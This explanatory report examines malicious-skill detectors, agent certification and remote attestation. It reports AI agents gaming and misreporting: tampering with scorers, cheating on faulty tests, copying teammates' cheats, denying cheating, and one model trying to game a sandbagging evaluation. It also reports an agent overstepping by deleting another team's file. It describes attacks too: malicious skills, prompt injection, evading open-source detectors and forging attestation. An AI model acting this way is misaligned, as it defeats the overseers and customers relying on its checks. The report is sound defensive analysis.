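Cisco's skill-scanner has the best overall score among the detectors that marketplaces use. The best of all six is skill-vetter, a skill that a ClawHub user published. Skill-vetter's results depend heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, it flagged 30.8% of the benign skills and caught only slightly more of the malicious ones.

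Yang and colleagues then sorted 2,790 findings behind false alarms by cause. The largest group (36%) concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings, usually for a legitimate purpose. One blocked skill, clawcall, makes phone calls for its user and sends its API key back to the company that issued it, which is how such services normally recognise a customer. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might in theory exploit, and 10% came from wording that resembled an injected command.

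Detectors with fixed rules tend to miss attacks written in plain English. Detectors that use a language model more often identified the attack but let the skill through anyway, as in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three models. In 92 of these, the model dismissed a harmful instruction because the skill's own files contained no code to carry it out. A model that reasoned this way would also dismiss the fake "prerequisites" in the ClawHavoc campaign, which told users to download the malware from elsewhere.

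The same detector can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Over three runs with identical settings, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills from Liu and colleagues' collection, and skill-vetter did so on a third. A publisher whose skill fails could therefore resubmit it unchanged, and it might pass.

Some of these faults are easy to correct. The researchers added instructions to skill-vetter to address the causes they had found, and its false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from about 66 to 9 out of 150 on one set of fresh skills. But on a benchmark they hadn't used in their analysis, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills before the change and 114 after it. The 7.0% miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of attack.

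False-alarm rates vary just as much between tests. Cisco's scanner, when run with a language model, flagged 17.8% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' study, but 1,465 of 4,000 (37%) in *MalSkillBench* (2026) and 40 of 60 (67%) in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which used a small local model.

### When attacks are rare, most warnings are wrong

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, roughly the proportion that Liu and colleagues reported. A detector with skill-vetter's error rates would catch 93% of the 160, or about 149. It would also flag 6.3% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 6,290. Only 149 of its 6,439 warnings, or 2.3%, would be for malicious skills.

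Suppose a proportion p of skills are malicious, and a detector flags a proportion r of those and a proportion f of the harmless ones. The share of its warnings that are right is then pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, even a modest f makes most warnings wrong. In Yang and colleagues' test, 95.7% of skill-vetter's warnings were right, because 60% of the skills were malicious.

Nobody knows the true proportion, p, which also varies between marketplaces and over time. Liu and colleagues almost certainly missed some attacks, while Yang and colleagues' relabelling would lower the count. The table applies the same error rates to three estimates of p.

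| Source of the estimate | Malicious per 100,000 | Caught | Harmless skills flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' collection, relabelled | 97 | 90 | 6,294 | 1.4% |
| The same collection, original labels (rounded) | 160 | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| Koi Security's audit of ClawHub, February 2026 | 11,936 | 11,100 | 5,548 | 67% |

The calculation also assumes that error rates from a benchmark hold in a real marketplace. False alarms may be rarer there, since some of the benign skills in the test looked so suspicious that earlier researchers had called them malicious. Misses are probably more common, given skill-vetter's result on the unfamiliar benchmark.

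Evidence from real marketplaces also suggests that most warnings are false. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. The team also used a language model to check whether the skills in 2,887 cases flagged by two scanners fitted the software projects around them. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. However, an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the researchers manually checked only 18 repositories.

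Whether a 2.3% hit rate is acceptable depends on who receives the warnings. Users who see 42 false alarms for every real one will soon ignore them all. For a marketplace's own staff, the same detector would cut the work from 100,000 skills to 6,439, or from 25 person-years to about 1.6, but it would miss 11 malicious skills. The staff would also be reading one harmless skill after another, and Anthropic's testers stopped paying attention in that situation. For half the warnings to be right at this prevalence, the detector would have to flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills, about a fortieth of skill-vetter's rate.

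### Choosing what people look at

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest stricter control over tasks that are critical or irreversible. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval, follows a similar principle. Claude can read files without review, and it can edit files inside the project without review because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

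Triage of this kind gives up protection wherever the stakes look low, and attackers can make a malicious skill look low-stakes. Yang and colleagues describe a skill called evilweather that looks up the weather but also adds a key to the file controlling remote logins, letting the key's owner log in to the machine. A reviewer who sorted skills by topic would check it last. Sorting by what a skill can access is safer, but skills usually run with all of their user's privileges, so their access may not differ much.

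A marketplace could review publishers instead of individual skills. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 49,592 skills on ClawHub under about 16,800 publisher names, so this would cut the number of reviews by about two-thirds. On Skills.sh, 7,950 owners account for roughly 80,000 skills. The marketplace would then depend on each publisher staying honest and keeping control of its account. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names a stranger could register again. A newcomer can also open several accounts. Banning every publisher with a flagged skill would be far too harsh, since 45.89% of the repositories on Skills.sh contain one.

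Random sampling takes even less review time but leaves almost every malicious skill in place. Reviewing 1,000 skills takes 500 hours, and if 0.16% of skills are malicious, about one sample in five will contain none. Sampling is more useful for measurement, because experts who examine a random selection of the skills a detector has passed can estimate how many attacks it misses, and therefore what share of all skills are malicious.

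Sampling can also deter bulk publishers. Liu and colleagues traced 85 malicious skills to a single actor. If reviewers checked 3% of all skills at random and removed everything from any author they caught, that actor would have a 92% chance of losing all 85. This works only if the reviewers recognise that the skills share an author.

### AI reviewers, with people on the hard cases

Another approach is to set the detector to give few enough warnings that people can check them all. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills this way for about $34 and got 359 warnings, which one person could review in four or five weeks at half an hour each. In their laboratory test, however, the same setting caught only about half of the malicious skills.

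Two of the researchers reviewed the 359 warnings independently. They judged 131 skills malicious and 27 harmless, and classed another 80 as security tools that could be used for attack or defence. They could not agree on the remaining 121, a third of the total. If a marketplace sends only its hardest cases to people, even competent reviewers will often disagree. The marketplace would need a rule for disputed skills. Blocking them would shut out honest security researchers, but admitting them would let in some attacks.

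Hou and Yang's SkillSieve spreads the work over several stages:

1. A free program looks for suspicious patterns and passes about 86% of skills.
2. A language model answers four separate questions about each of the rest, such as whether the skill needs the permissions it asks for.
3. Three models from different companies judge the skills that still look dangerous. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again.
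4. If two of the three then call a skill safe and one calls it malicious, the system blocks it and a person decides.

On 390 labelled skills, the full system caught 94.5% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.5% of the benign ones, at an average cost of about $0.006 per skill. Of the 83 skills that reached the three models, only four went to a person. If 160 in every 100,000 skills were malicious, about 9% of the system's warnings would be correct, four times the share for skill-vetter, but the test included only 55 malicious skills.

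SkillSieve still missed three of those 55. Its first two stages flagged all three, but the final stage cleared them, which it does only if every model classifies a skill as safe. So three models from three companies made the same mistake on each skill, and no person saw the cases because there was no disagreement to trigger a review. Adding models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

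A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier ran on a Claude model and judged the actions of Claude agents. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, which is much the same mistake an overeager agent makes. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but this doesn't help when the classifier blocks nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

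Attackers can also try to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can influence its decision about an action. A skill detector can't take this precaution because it has to judge the same text that might mislead it.

All the detectors that Yang and colleagues tested are open source, so an attacker can also run them privately and reword a malicious skill until it passes. A marketplace could keep one of its detectors secret to prevent this, but honest publishers would then find it harder to learn why that detector rejected their skills.

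## What does certification tell you about an agent?

An employer that cannot examine every agent itself can rely on someone else's examination. In the Lisbon trip, the travel company's agent could refuse to deal with any hotel's agent that lacks a certificate from an examiner it accepts. Thousands of parties could rely on one examination, which would justify spending weeks on an agent rather than the half hour a marketplace reviewer spends.

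The travel company would then depend on several parties it has never met. One organisation writes the standard. An examiner checks an agent, or the company behind it, against that standard, and an accreditation body checks that the examiner is competent and impartial. If the agent passes, the examiner or the standard's owner issues a credential. The travel company verifies the credential's signature, its expiry date and the name of the agent, but it doesn't see how the examination or accreditation was carried out.

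The certificate also has to match the agent that is running. A hotel could present a genuine certificate for last year's agent while running a different agent. Remote attestation can help detect this if the hotel's machines support it.

### Does the examiner look at the company or the agent?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and risk assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit in two stages. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. It covers the organisation's management system, so a hotel chain could hold one even if no auditor had tried to trick its booking agent.

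AIUC-1 certifies the agent itself. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025, and it has more than 50 controls, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An auditor reviews the vendor's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, according to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit for the scheme. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

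Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society categories. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two society controls, on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, that both begin "Implement or document guardrails".

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. For most of these, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the law's requirements. Some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need outside inspection, go to an independent examiner called a notified body. A hotel-booking agent would normally fall outside the high-risk class.

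| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | International standards bodies | AIUC | EU legislators, with detail from standards bodies |
| Who examines | A certification body that the company hires | An auditor that the vendor chooses, while AIUC tests the agent | Usually the provider itself |
| Who approves outside examiners | National accreditation bodies | AIUC | National authorities |
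| What they examine | How the company manages AI | One agent's controls and behaviour | One system's design, documentation and risk management |

Buyers can easily confuse the first two columns because the same firms work in both. BSI, the British standards company, audits operational controls for AIUC-1 and advertises accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies. That accreditation covers its ISO/IEC 42001 work, but only AIUC vouches for the AIUC-1 auditors.

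An AIUC-1 certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes. The framework doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its agents to submit, with which tools and data. Schellman, the scheme's first accredited auditor, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which is sensible but leaves the others unexamined. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

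### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose an examiner gives an agent 300 booking tasks and it completes all of them correctly. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails a proportion p of tasks and the runs are independent, its chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

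The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and an agent with that failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million tasks. Lowering the bound to 100 failures in a million would take 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

A passing result is weaker evidence of reliability if the vendor can retake the test. An agent that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks in a test. If its vendor can take the test 20 times, with fresh tasks each time, and report only the best result, the chance of reporting a perfect score rises to about 63%. A relying party therefore needs to know how many attempts the vendor made.

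The runs also have to be independent, and "thousands of adversarial prompts" may not be. If an examiner writes 30 attacks and rewords each 100 times, the agent may respond to every version of an attack the same way. The evidence would then be closer to 30 runs than to 3,000, and 30 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 10%.

An average failure rate also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes a contest in November 2026 in which people tried to break models' safeguards. The most resistant model's safeguards failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then try the successful prompt on every other agent built on that model.

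### From the test to real work

The 3/n bound applies to real work only if real tasks resemble the test. An examiner who tests a booking agent only with tidy English requests learns little about how it handles a cancellation policy written in Portuguese or a guest review containing a hidden instruction.

Even a realistic set of tasks may give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. The trade news site Forkast describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model tried to game one assessment of whether it would deliberately underperform. In about 70% of those samples, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy didn't work. Examiners can't count on models guessing this badly, particularly when a published standard describes what the tests are for.

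Examiners can't rely on asking a model afterwards whether it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute found that models do not reliably admit an attempt to cheat, and that they said it was wrong in under half of cases. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules, but examiners still need their own record of what the agent did.

Results also differ widely between models. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini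 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Google also makes Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a customer could not predict a model's behaviour from a certificate for the company's processes. A product name such as Claude Opus isn't specific enough either, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The estimates are rough because there were so few scenarios (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise.

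A good score on one hazard does not imply a good score on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating. A relying party that sends an agent onto the open web may care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

### The company an agent keeps

All these figures describe agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway,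 typically by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An examiner who tested only agents working alone would not have found the 94% rate.

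Other models reacted less strongly. In a later experiment, gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheat and in 86% when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. By the 3/n rule, its true cheating rate could still be as high as 3.6%, and the true bound is probably higher because Vaid's groups of 84 mostly consisted of six attempts at each of 14 problems.

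Instructions, as well as teammates, affected whether agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. A company might change a certified agent's behaviour more by adding one such sentence to its instructions than by replacing its model.

Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission, but they also see working code in the record, which may explain why so many copied a rejected cheat.

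The effect has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Nobody has shown that a booking agent would overcharge customers because it saw another agent do so.

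Certified agents can also fail when they work together, even if each behaves exactly as certified. Suppose the hotel's agent holds a room for ten minutes, and the payment service takes up to fifteen minutes to approve a large charge. Both meet their specifications, but some customers will pay for rooms that the hotel has already released. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover.

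Small individual risks also add up. If 20 agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing at their part of a job, the chance that at least one fails is 18%. Vaid's results show that failures may not be independent, in which case we can't calculate the group's risk from individual failure rates alone. An examiner could test the whole group, but the chain of agents in the Lisbon trip exists for one evening and has no owner who could apply for a certificate.

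### Why a certifier might pass a bad agent

The company that wants a certificate usually pays for it, so a strict certifier risks losing customers. Good evidence of the consequences comes from an older market, the "trust" seals that websites once displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared two seal programmes using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots signed up for mailing lists, downloaded programs and recorded the spam and spyware that followed.

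A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A test can distinguish good applicants from bad ones and still not meet this condition if the owners of bad agents are more likely to apply, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose the test passes 90% of good agents and 45% of bad ones, but 30% of good agents' owners apply and 60% of bad agents' owners do, because they have more need of reassurance. Then 27% of each group is certified, and a relying party learns nothing from the certificate about whether an agent is good. If bad agents' owners apply any more often than that, a certified agent is more likely to be bad than an uncertified one.

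In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known programme, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. He put the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's sites at only 5.4%, so a visitor to a certified site was probably safe, but the seal was not evidence of that. A seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, was a positive but limited signal.

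TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, according to a source that Edelman cites. TRUSTe also concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A worthless seal can stay in use for years because some visitors never learn to ignore it, and because a certifier that starts with reputable members can continue to benefit from their reputation.

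TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The objection to using SiteAdvisor has some force, because TRUSTe was certifying privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful software. But visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Of the four bad examples Edelman named, TRUSTe said two had left the programme and one had appeared on its list by mistake. The fourth made tracking software and kept its seal, which covered its website but not the software.

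AIUC has several conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits auditors, tests agents, issues certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Schellman says AIUC also helps applicants find gaps in their controls before the audit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

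AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This is a better incentive than TRUSTe had, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. A firm that mainly earns commission on another insurer's policies has less to lose from wrongly certifying an agent. An insurer also pays only for harm that the policy covers and somebody claims for, so it has little reason to look for small overcharges that customers never notice.

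Legal liability could fill part of that gap by letting victims sue a careless certifier, but at present it offers little. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Certifiers facing lawsuits might also certify less, by narrowing the scope of their certificates and adding exclusions.

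Publishing results lets outsiders check a certifier's work, as Edelman did with TRUSTe. A TRUSTe representative, commenting under the company's reply, acknowledged that some companies had left the programme because Edelman pointed them out. Gray Swan publishes every model's results on its tracker and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to Faisal, it pays for these public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers, so it too faces commercial pressure. The most useful figures for a certifier to publish would be how many applicants failed and how certified agents behaved afterwards.

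### Who could run the shared infrastructure?

An agent must be able to check a certificate in the middle of a task if certificates are to work between agents that have no prior relationship. Somebody has to give agents names that other companies' software recognises, publish the issuers' public keys, record which credentials are still valid and deal with complaints about issuers. A government agency, a non-profit standards group, a certifier such as AIUC or a large commercial platform could each do some of this.

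NIST, the US standards agency, has so far taken a supporting role. In a February 2026 concept paper, it proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, using products already on the market. Such a demonstration could help companies choose compatible products, but it would not make NIST responsible for issuing credentials or judging agents. A post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

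Non-profit groups are working on the formats. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include technology companies and banks, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are "still maturing". The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes KYA-OS, a specification that Vouched, an identity verification company, donated in March. It gives an agent an identifier linked to its public keys, and expresses the agent's permissions as signed credentials that another organisation can check without a prior arrangement. The specification has three levels. Companies can start at the lowest with the login tokens they already use. The second level adds the new identifiers and a way to revoke credentials, and the third adds permanent audit records.

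In early demonstrations, KYA-OS let a shop verify which agent was buying, for which person and with what permission. A certifier could put a test result in the same kind of signed credential, which would make the result easier to check but no more accurate.

Adoption is a larger obstacle than design. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats and depend on different issuers, and that no single standard covers an agent's whole lifecycle. According to figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, a relying party can't tell which of them a certificate describes.

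Even with a common format, each relying party has to choose which issuers to trust, so it needs an allowlist of certifiers. Browser makers keep such lists for website certificates and have used them to discipline issuers. In 2018 Chrome and Firefox began rejecting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, after it repeatedly broke the rules for issuing them. A platform that many agents depend on could put the same pressure on careless certifiers. It could also use its list to keep out competitors' agents, as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing.

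## What can remote attestation prove about a running agent?

Remote attestation lets the travel company's agent check that the hotel is running the booking agent named on its certificate. The hotel's machine sends evidence of the software it has loaded, signed with a key that is held in the machine's hardware and that the hotel's staff should not be able to extract.

Remote attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or a virtual machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. Even the operating system cannot read or alter what runs inside it. Phones use TEEs to protect biometric logins and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

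### The protocol, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, with three main roles. The attester is the machine whose software is in question. The verifier checks the evidence the attester supplies, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In the Lisbon trip, the hotel's server is the attester and the travel company's agent is the relying party. The agent can verify the evidence itself or leave that to a specialist service.

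An exchange might go like this:

1. The hotel's server loads the booking program into the TEE. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and keeps the result, the measurement m.
2. The travel company's agent sends a request x, and the verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The program produces an answer r and computes a commitment to the exchange, d = Hash(x, r).
4. The hardware signs m, d and the random number together with its attestation key.
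5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer. It compares m with a reference value, the known hash of the approved program, and recomputes d from the request and the answer.

If the hotel has changed one line of the program, m no longer matches. If somebody alters the answer on its way, the commitment d doesn't match, and if the hotel resends last month's evidence, the random number is wrong. The verifier also needs to know what the program identified by m does, because a dishonest program could commit to an answer it never gave.

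Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested these checks on an emulated security chip. Evidence from an unmodified platform passed. The verifier found a mismatch when Sokolov changed the hash that stood for the model, and it rejected both replayed evidence and a forged outcome attached to genuine evidence. The test shows that the protocol's logic works, but it cannot show how well real hardware resists tampering by its owner, because an emulated chip is ordinary software.

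An agent that deals with many unfamiliar parties can avoid repeating the whole procedure for each one by using what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model. The attester takes its evidence to a verifier once, receives a signed result and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, each relying party forwards the evidence to a verifier of its own choice. The passport model saves time, but the signed result describes the machine as it was when the verifier checked it.

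### Whom must the relying party still trust?

Sokolov writes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The travel company no longer has to take the hotel's word about its software, but it has to trust the manufacturer, which designed the TEE and installed or certified its keys. It also has to trust the verifier, and to trust that whoever supplied the reference value read the program before approving it.

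The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with proprietary code can prove that something ran correctly, but a relying party that doesn't know the code learns little from the proof. One solution is for an auditor to inspect the code privately and sign a statement about its hash. The relying party then needs only the hash, and the auditor's certificate applies to one exact program instead of a product name.

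Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so people may trust a device on their own premises and distrust an identical device on somebody else's. Researchers published physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. An attacker who extracts an attestation key can sign any measurement, and every check in step 5 will pass.

This weakness matters more for strangers' agents than for a company's own servers, because the hotel may own the hardware that produces the evidence about its agent. The travel company could accept evidence only from machines in an independent cloud company's data centre. The hotel would then have no physical access to the machines, though the cloud company would.

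### Proving that a guardrail ran

Developers often say that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's requests and answers, protects their users, but users cannot see whether it is switched on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a developer prove that the guardrail is on while keeping the agent secret.

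The developer places an open-source guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, through which all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls must pass. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the private agent, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement together with the commitment d, and anyone with the wrapper's public code can check the result.

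Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed evidence in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation has no obvious mistakes.

Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38% slower. Producing the evidence took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the protected environment has to hold a whole operating system and so needs a larger machine. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50, a small expense for a travel company but one that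 might deter a hobbyist.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as one of safety. One of the two guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their tests, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and find wording that gets past it. The unmeasured agent might also attack the wrapper from inside, for example by running commands in the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, which cannot execute anything by themselves.

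The test system has another gap. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and its guardrail, Llama Guard, were both accessed through commercial APIs and ran outside the TEE on machines that nobody had measured. The attestation evidence covers the program that sent the text and the address it used, but it doesn't identify the model that produced either the agent's replies or the guardrail's verdicts.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

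In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested attestation together with checks on identity and permissions. They simulated eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and a team of five agents that did university office work such as admissions and financial aid. Every request had to pass a checkpoint outside the agents' models. For attestation, the checkpoint compared the agent's model, its web-search tool and a hash of its system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions.

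The attack tests involved two of the eight organisations. Nguyen and Husain ran most of the 14 attacks 75 times each (five wordings, five models and three repeats), and a panel of five models judged whether each attempt had been stopped. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% when every check was on.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks | Check that made the difference |
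|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Certificate |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Certificate |
| Authority vouches for an organisation it doesn't own | 75% | 100% | Certificate |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Certificate authority's list of revoked partners |
| Model replaced | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
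| Tool replaced | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| System prompt replaced | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Old transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% | Permission |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Permission |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Bulk export by an insider | 96% | 81% | None |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
| Data from two offices combined into a profile | 31% | 32% | None |

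Without attestation, nothing stopped an attacker from replacing the model. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work, and the agent's key and certificate were still valid. The models themselves resisted the other attacks to varying degrees. Two never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. Attestation made no difference to prompt injection, because the hidden instruction arrives in the data and leaves the model, tools and system prompt unchanged.

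The fall from 96% to 81% for the insider has no apparent cause. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise where no check targets the attack. Some baseline figures may also be wrong, since a few models returned empty replies that the judges may have scored. Nguyen and Husain inferred some results for three attacks from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share that was stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

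A more serious limit is that the experiment's "attestation" checkpoint compared a few values inside one computer process, without signed evidence or protected hardware. The 100% results show that the comparison works when the machine reports its software accurately. An attacker who controlled the machine could report the approved model and run a different one. The low overhead, 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request, also reflects this design. Hardware evidence took Jin and colleagues about 98 milliseconds to produce, over 500 times as long.

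The simulation also checked an agent's software only once, where a request first entered the federation, and did not check the agents that the request reached later. In the Lisbon trip, such a system would check the travel company's agent but not the hotel's.

Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that lets an organisation check a stranger's agent by requiring each request to carry a signed report of the caller's model, tools and prompt. However, the caller's own machine writes that report, and the published results come from a simulation, not from the package.

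### What a matching hash leaves open

A measurement is a hash, so it identifies a program but doesn't describe how the program behaves. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) can give different outputs for the same input, so knowing exactly which agent is running isn't enough to predict how it will act. If m matches, the travel company knows that the hotel runs the agent an examiner tested. It still has to evaluate the certificate to judge whether the tests were any good.

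A match between the reported and expected measurements covers only what the hardware measured. Two agents with the same weights but different system prompts and tools would produce the same measurement if only the weights were measured. Many systems measure the operating system at startup. Sokolov notes that attesting to a particular model requires the operator to include the model in the measurement, which not all operators do. A relying party should therefore check what was measured before trusting a match.

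The measurement usually doesn't cover what the agent reads after it starts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the remote system "was launched with the approved software state". If the agent reads a guest review with a planted instruction an hour later, its measurement will still match.

### When the model belongs to somebody else

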